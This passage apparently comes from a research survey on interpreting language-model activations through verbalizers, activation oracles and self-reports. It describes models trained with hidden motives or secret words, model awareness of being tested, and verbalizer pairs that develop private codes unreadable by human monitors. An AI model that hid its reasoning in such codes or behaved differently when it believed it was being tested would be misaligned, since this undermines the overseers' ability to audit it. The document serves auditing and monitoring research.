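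The descriptions have also been useful in audits. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. That language appeared in the descriptions long before Claude wrote any of it, which led researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

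Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Automated auditors that could read the descriptions, but not the training data, found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools.

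The descriptions also contain many invented details. A description of an activation from a passage on Korean history might name a chronicle that isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general statements about a text's theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that true statements were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the estimates improved.

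### Answering questions about activations

Researchers can instead train a model, called the decoder, to answer questions about activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's *LatentQA* (2026) does this with conversations in which some fact is known. For example, a user tells a model to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next reply. The researchers take activations from the conversation and pair them with a question about how the model engages the user. The user's instruction provides the correct answer, and training corrects the decoder when it answers incorrectly.

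Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* extends the method to a wider range of training data and questions. In one test, researchers had trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, and an oracle could identify the word from the model's activations.

These models come closer than the verbalizer to learning English as people do, because training corrects their answers for being false. But training checks each answer against a fact about the conversation, and it only covers questions whose answers researchers already know. People mostly want to ask an oracle about other things.

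Its answers to those other questions have been disappointing. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that 49.4% of responses in its tests were generic, and many were too vague to be proved wrong. When researchers pressed for details, the oracles gave confident but invented answers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that many apparent successes may be *text inversion*, in which the oracle infers the words near the activation and paraphrases them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports modest but significant improvements from using training data that an oracle could not master by text inversion.

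An auditor who asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian may also get a plausible guess prompted by the question. The verbalizer mentioned the Russian language without being asked about it, so that is stronger evidence.

### A code that only the partner can read

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they might come to use English words in ways of their own. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this with small language models trained on stories made from a template. Each story had a named character, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the character, place and object but before the activity and ending, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

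In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, juggled and found a bead. The verbalizer described a story in which Mia was at a market with a mirror, painted and found a shell. Dingeto replaced one word of this description at a time and measured how much worse the reconstructor's estimate became, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Word in the description | Word in the story | Fall in score when replaced |
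|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The description scored 0.94, but that score depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. Dingeto calls such wording a private code. It appeared in all five runs of the standard training method, across two kinds of story.

To check that the code was specific to the original verbalizer and reconstructor, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's texts. The share of words in coded positions that affected the estimate fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True words that had affected the original reconstructor's estimate still affected the new one's, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at reading.

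There is little sign of such codes in larger systems so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French, and the scores fell only slightly. These changes should have broken a code that relied on particular words. The researchers still think enough further training would probably produce one. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) studied a publicly released pair for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Substituting a typical paraphrase by another model moved the estimate only 2.1% as far as substituting a description of a different conversation. But 5% of paraphrases moved it more than a quarter as far as the different description did, and a reader could not tell which ones.

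Dingeto found a different problem with a released pair for the same model. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but changing a specific claim noticeably affected the estimate for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound because the test misses some dependence. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell to 0.04 when Dingeto masked all the content words, so it seems to reflect the general topic.

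### Why the code is not a private language

The verbalizer can misuse its code, unlike Wittgenstein's diarist, who had no way to misuse his sign "S". If it wrote "mirror" where the code required "market", its partner's estimate would get worse, and training would make the mistake less common.

The two models arguably have a small practice of their own, since each is trained in response to what the other does. But an outsider who knows only English cannot apply its standard. A person will take "mirror" to mean a mirror, and the independent reconstructor also could not use the word as the original reconstructor did. With enough examples, someone might work out the code, as people eventually did with Pepys's shorthand. So the code is secret, like the spies' remark about roses, but not private in Wittgenstein's sense.

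This is a problem for the view that a shared practice is enough to make a description understandable, because the practice has to include the people who read the description. A private code in ordinary words is also easier to miss than an unreadable one, because "mirror" looks like a word everyone already knows how to use.

### Finding the right activation

Even a description that uses no code may help identify an activation without explaining what it does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

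Their other example describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model's decision to soften bad news. The first half of this description may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not change the score, although it would completely change the explanation.

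Denamganaï tested how well a released verbalizer and reconstructor could distinguish true descriptions of activations from false ones. The reconstructor estimated the activation from each of two descriptions, and the description that gave the closer estimate won. The verbalizer's description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat versions of itself with one altered claim only 60.2% of the time, and the uncertainty range included the 50% expected from guessing.

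One altered version changed a user's question from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. On average, such edits increased the error in the estimate's direction by 0.06 degrees, while light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording true claims therefore reduced the reconstructor's accuracy more than making a claim false while barely changing the words.

This experiment assumes that the verbalizer's original description was true. Some of the claims may have been false before they were altered, and then there would have been no reason to prefer the original. The experiment also tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it. The results might be better or worse for claims about what a model plans or intends.

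An independently developed pair gave similar results. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev (2026) used the pair's descriptions to pick the right activation from 1,000 and succeeded 95.7% of the time. Denamganaï notes that linear probes were better than the descriptions at classifying the same activations. In a test with arithmetic problems such as 4 × 7, a probe got the first digit of the answer right every time on problems of medium difficulty, while the decoder mostly wrote numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the problem. Chalnev recommends a probe if one already knows what to ask. A description is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, but it is also harder to check in that case.

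The head start also affects what a verbalizer writes. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained a pair that began with implausible statements. Its final score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary pair, even though a judge model rated 99.3% of its statements implausible. According to Denamganaï's summary, the share of the ordinary pair's statements that the judge found plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. The judge may have been too strict, but its ratings give no reason to think that statements are more likely to be true when the score is high.

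The rabbit and reward experiments are better evidence than any score, because they tested Claude's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiments show a causal connection, but argue that an edit to "penalty" could have worked the same way whether the activation held a belief about rewards or only a representation of the instructions.

Šekrst and Geld make a similar point about the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic found signs of this awareness in the descriptions for 26% of the problems in a standard programming test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became less common when researchers made tests more realistic or steered the model away from the idea of a test, and more common when they steered it towards that idea. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that tracked artificial prompts or the format of test questions would change in the same ways.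 An auditor who reads "graded exercise" therefore has good evidence that something inside the model distinguishes tests from real use, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being graded.

### Reading the model or restating its input

A verbalizer might only guess the text the model has just read. Denamganaï reports Audrey Anurin's conclusion that much of the released pairs' success comes from common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it could recognise a sum from the activation and work out the answer itself, even if the model under study had not yet done so.

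Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with models whose secrets were not in the text. They used three versions of each of four language models, trained to hint at the word "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. They then applied verbalizers that had learned to describe only the original models.

The prompts contained none of the secret words. At positions where all three versions had received the same text, the verbalizer named the right secret word 12–25% of the time and one of the wrong ones at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations. Descriptions can therefore reveal something that the input does not, even if many largely summarize the input.

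### Letting outsiders check

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, is to train the model under study as well as the models that read it. RECAP adds simple classifiers that have to recover chosen facts from the model's activations. When they fail, training adjusts both the classifiers and the model's weights. In the story experiments, new verbalizers got the chosen facts right almost every time after this training, and the private codes disappeared. The change had almost no effect on how well the models predicted text.

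The results were more modest for Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. When a verbalizer mentioned one of 64 chosen words as present, it was right 44% of the time, up from 6% without RECAP. Separately trained probes did better, rating a true claim above a false one about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. They also remained reliable when Dingeto swapped true words for false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high.

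RECAP protects only facts that researchers choose in advance, and most of the benefit was gone after 250 steps of further training without the classifiers. The model may also store a fact without using it. But RECAP checks whether an activation carries the right information, by a standard that people set, and changes the model when it doesn't. Ordinary training never did this for the wolf direction.

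Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, separate proposing a description from judging it. Their method uses clues such as "black" to propose phrases like "black hole". It then computes an activation pattern for each phrase and compares it with the activation under study. The method ranked the right phrase in the top ten for up to 54.5% of their test prompts, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. Replacing one phrase's pattern with another's also shifted the model's answers in the expected direction. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list of candidates, it ranked in the top ten at least 80% of the time, which suggests that the main difficulty was proposing the right phrase.

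Other proposals remain untested. Denamganaï suggests rewarding verbalizers for texts that distinguish true descriptions from similar false ones. Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors list claims about what an activation does separately from the details that identify it, and test a sample of those claims by steering. They would also require stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

### Correcting a model's own report

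Another option is to ask the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the model may work out an answer from the whole conversation instead of reporting what it represented at the time, and that it may not be honest.

Researchers can avoid the first problem by adding something to the activations that isn't in the conversation. In experiments published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a direction for a known concept to models' activations and asked the models about it. They could sometimes name the concept. Because Lindsey had chosen the concept, whether an answer was correct depended on what he had added to the activations, not on how confident the model was.

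That gives a model's report a standard of correctness, but Lindsey only scored the answers and did not use the mistakes to teach the models to report better. Activation oracles are corrected during training, so each mistake changes their later answers. But these corrections are based on facts about conversations, and the oracles learn to read another model's activations instead of reporting their own.

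Researchers could combine the two by correcting a model's wrong reports about added concepts and then testing it on new ones. This practice would cover the model's internal states, though researchers would still correct the model and not the reverse. It would also be limited to states they had put there. If the model later reported a plan it had formed itself, researchers would have no right answer to compare the report with, so they would have to test it by changing the activations and watching what the model did.
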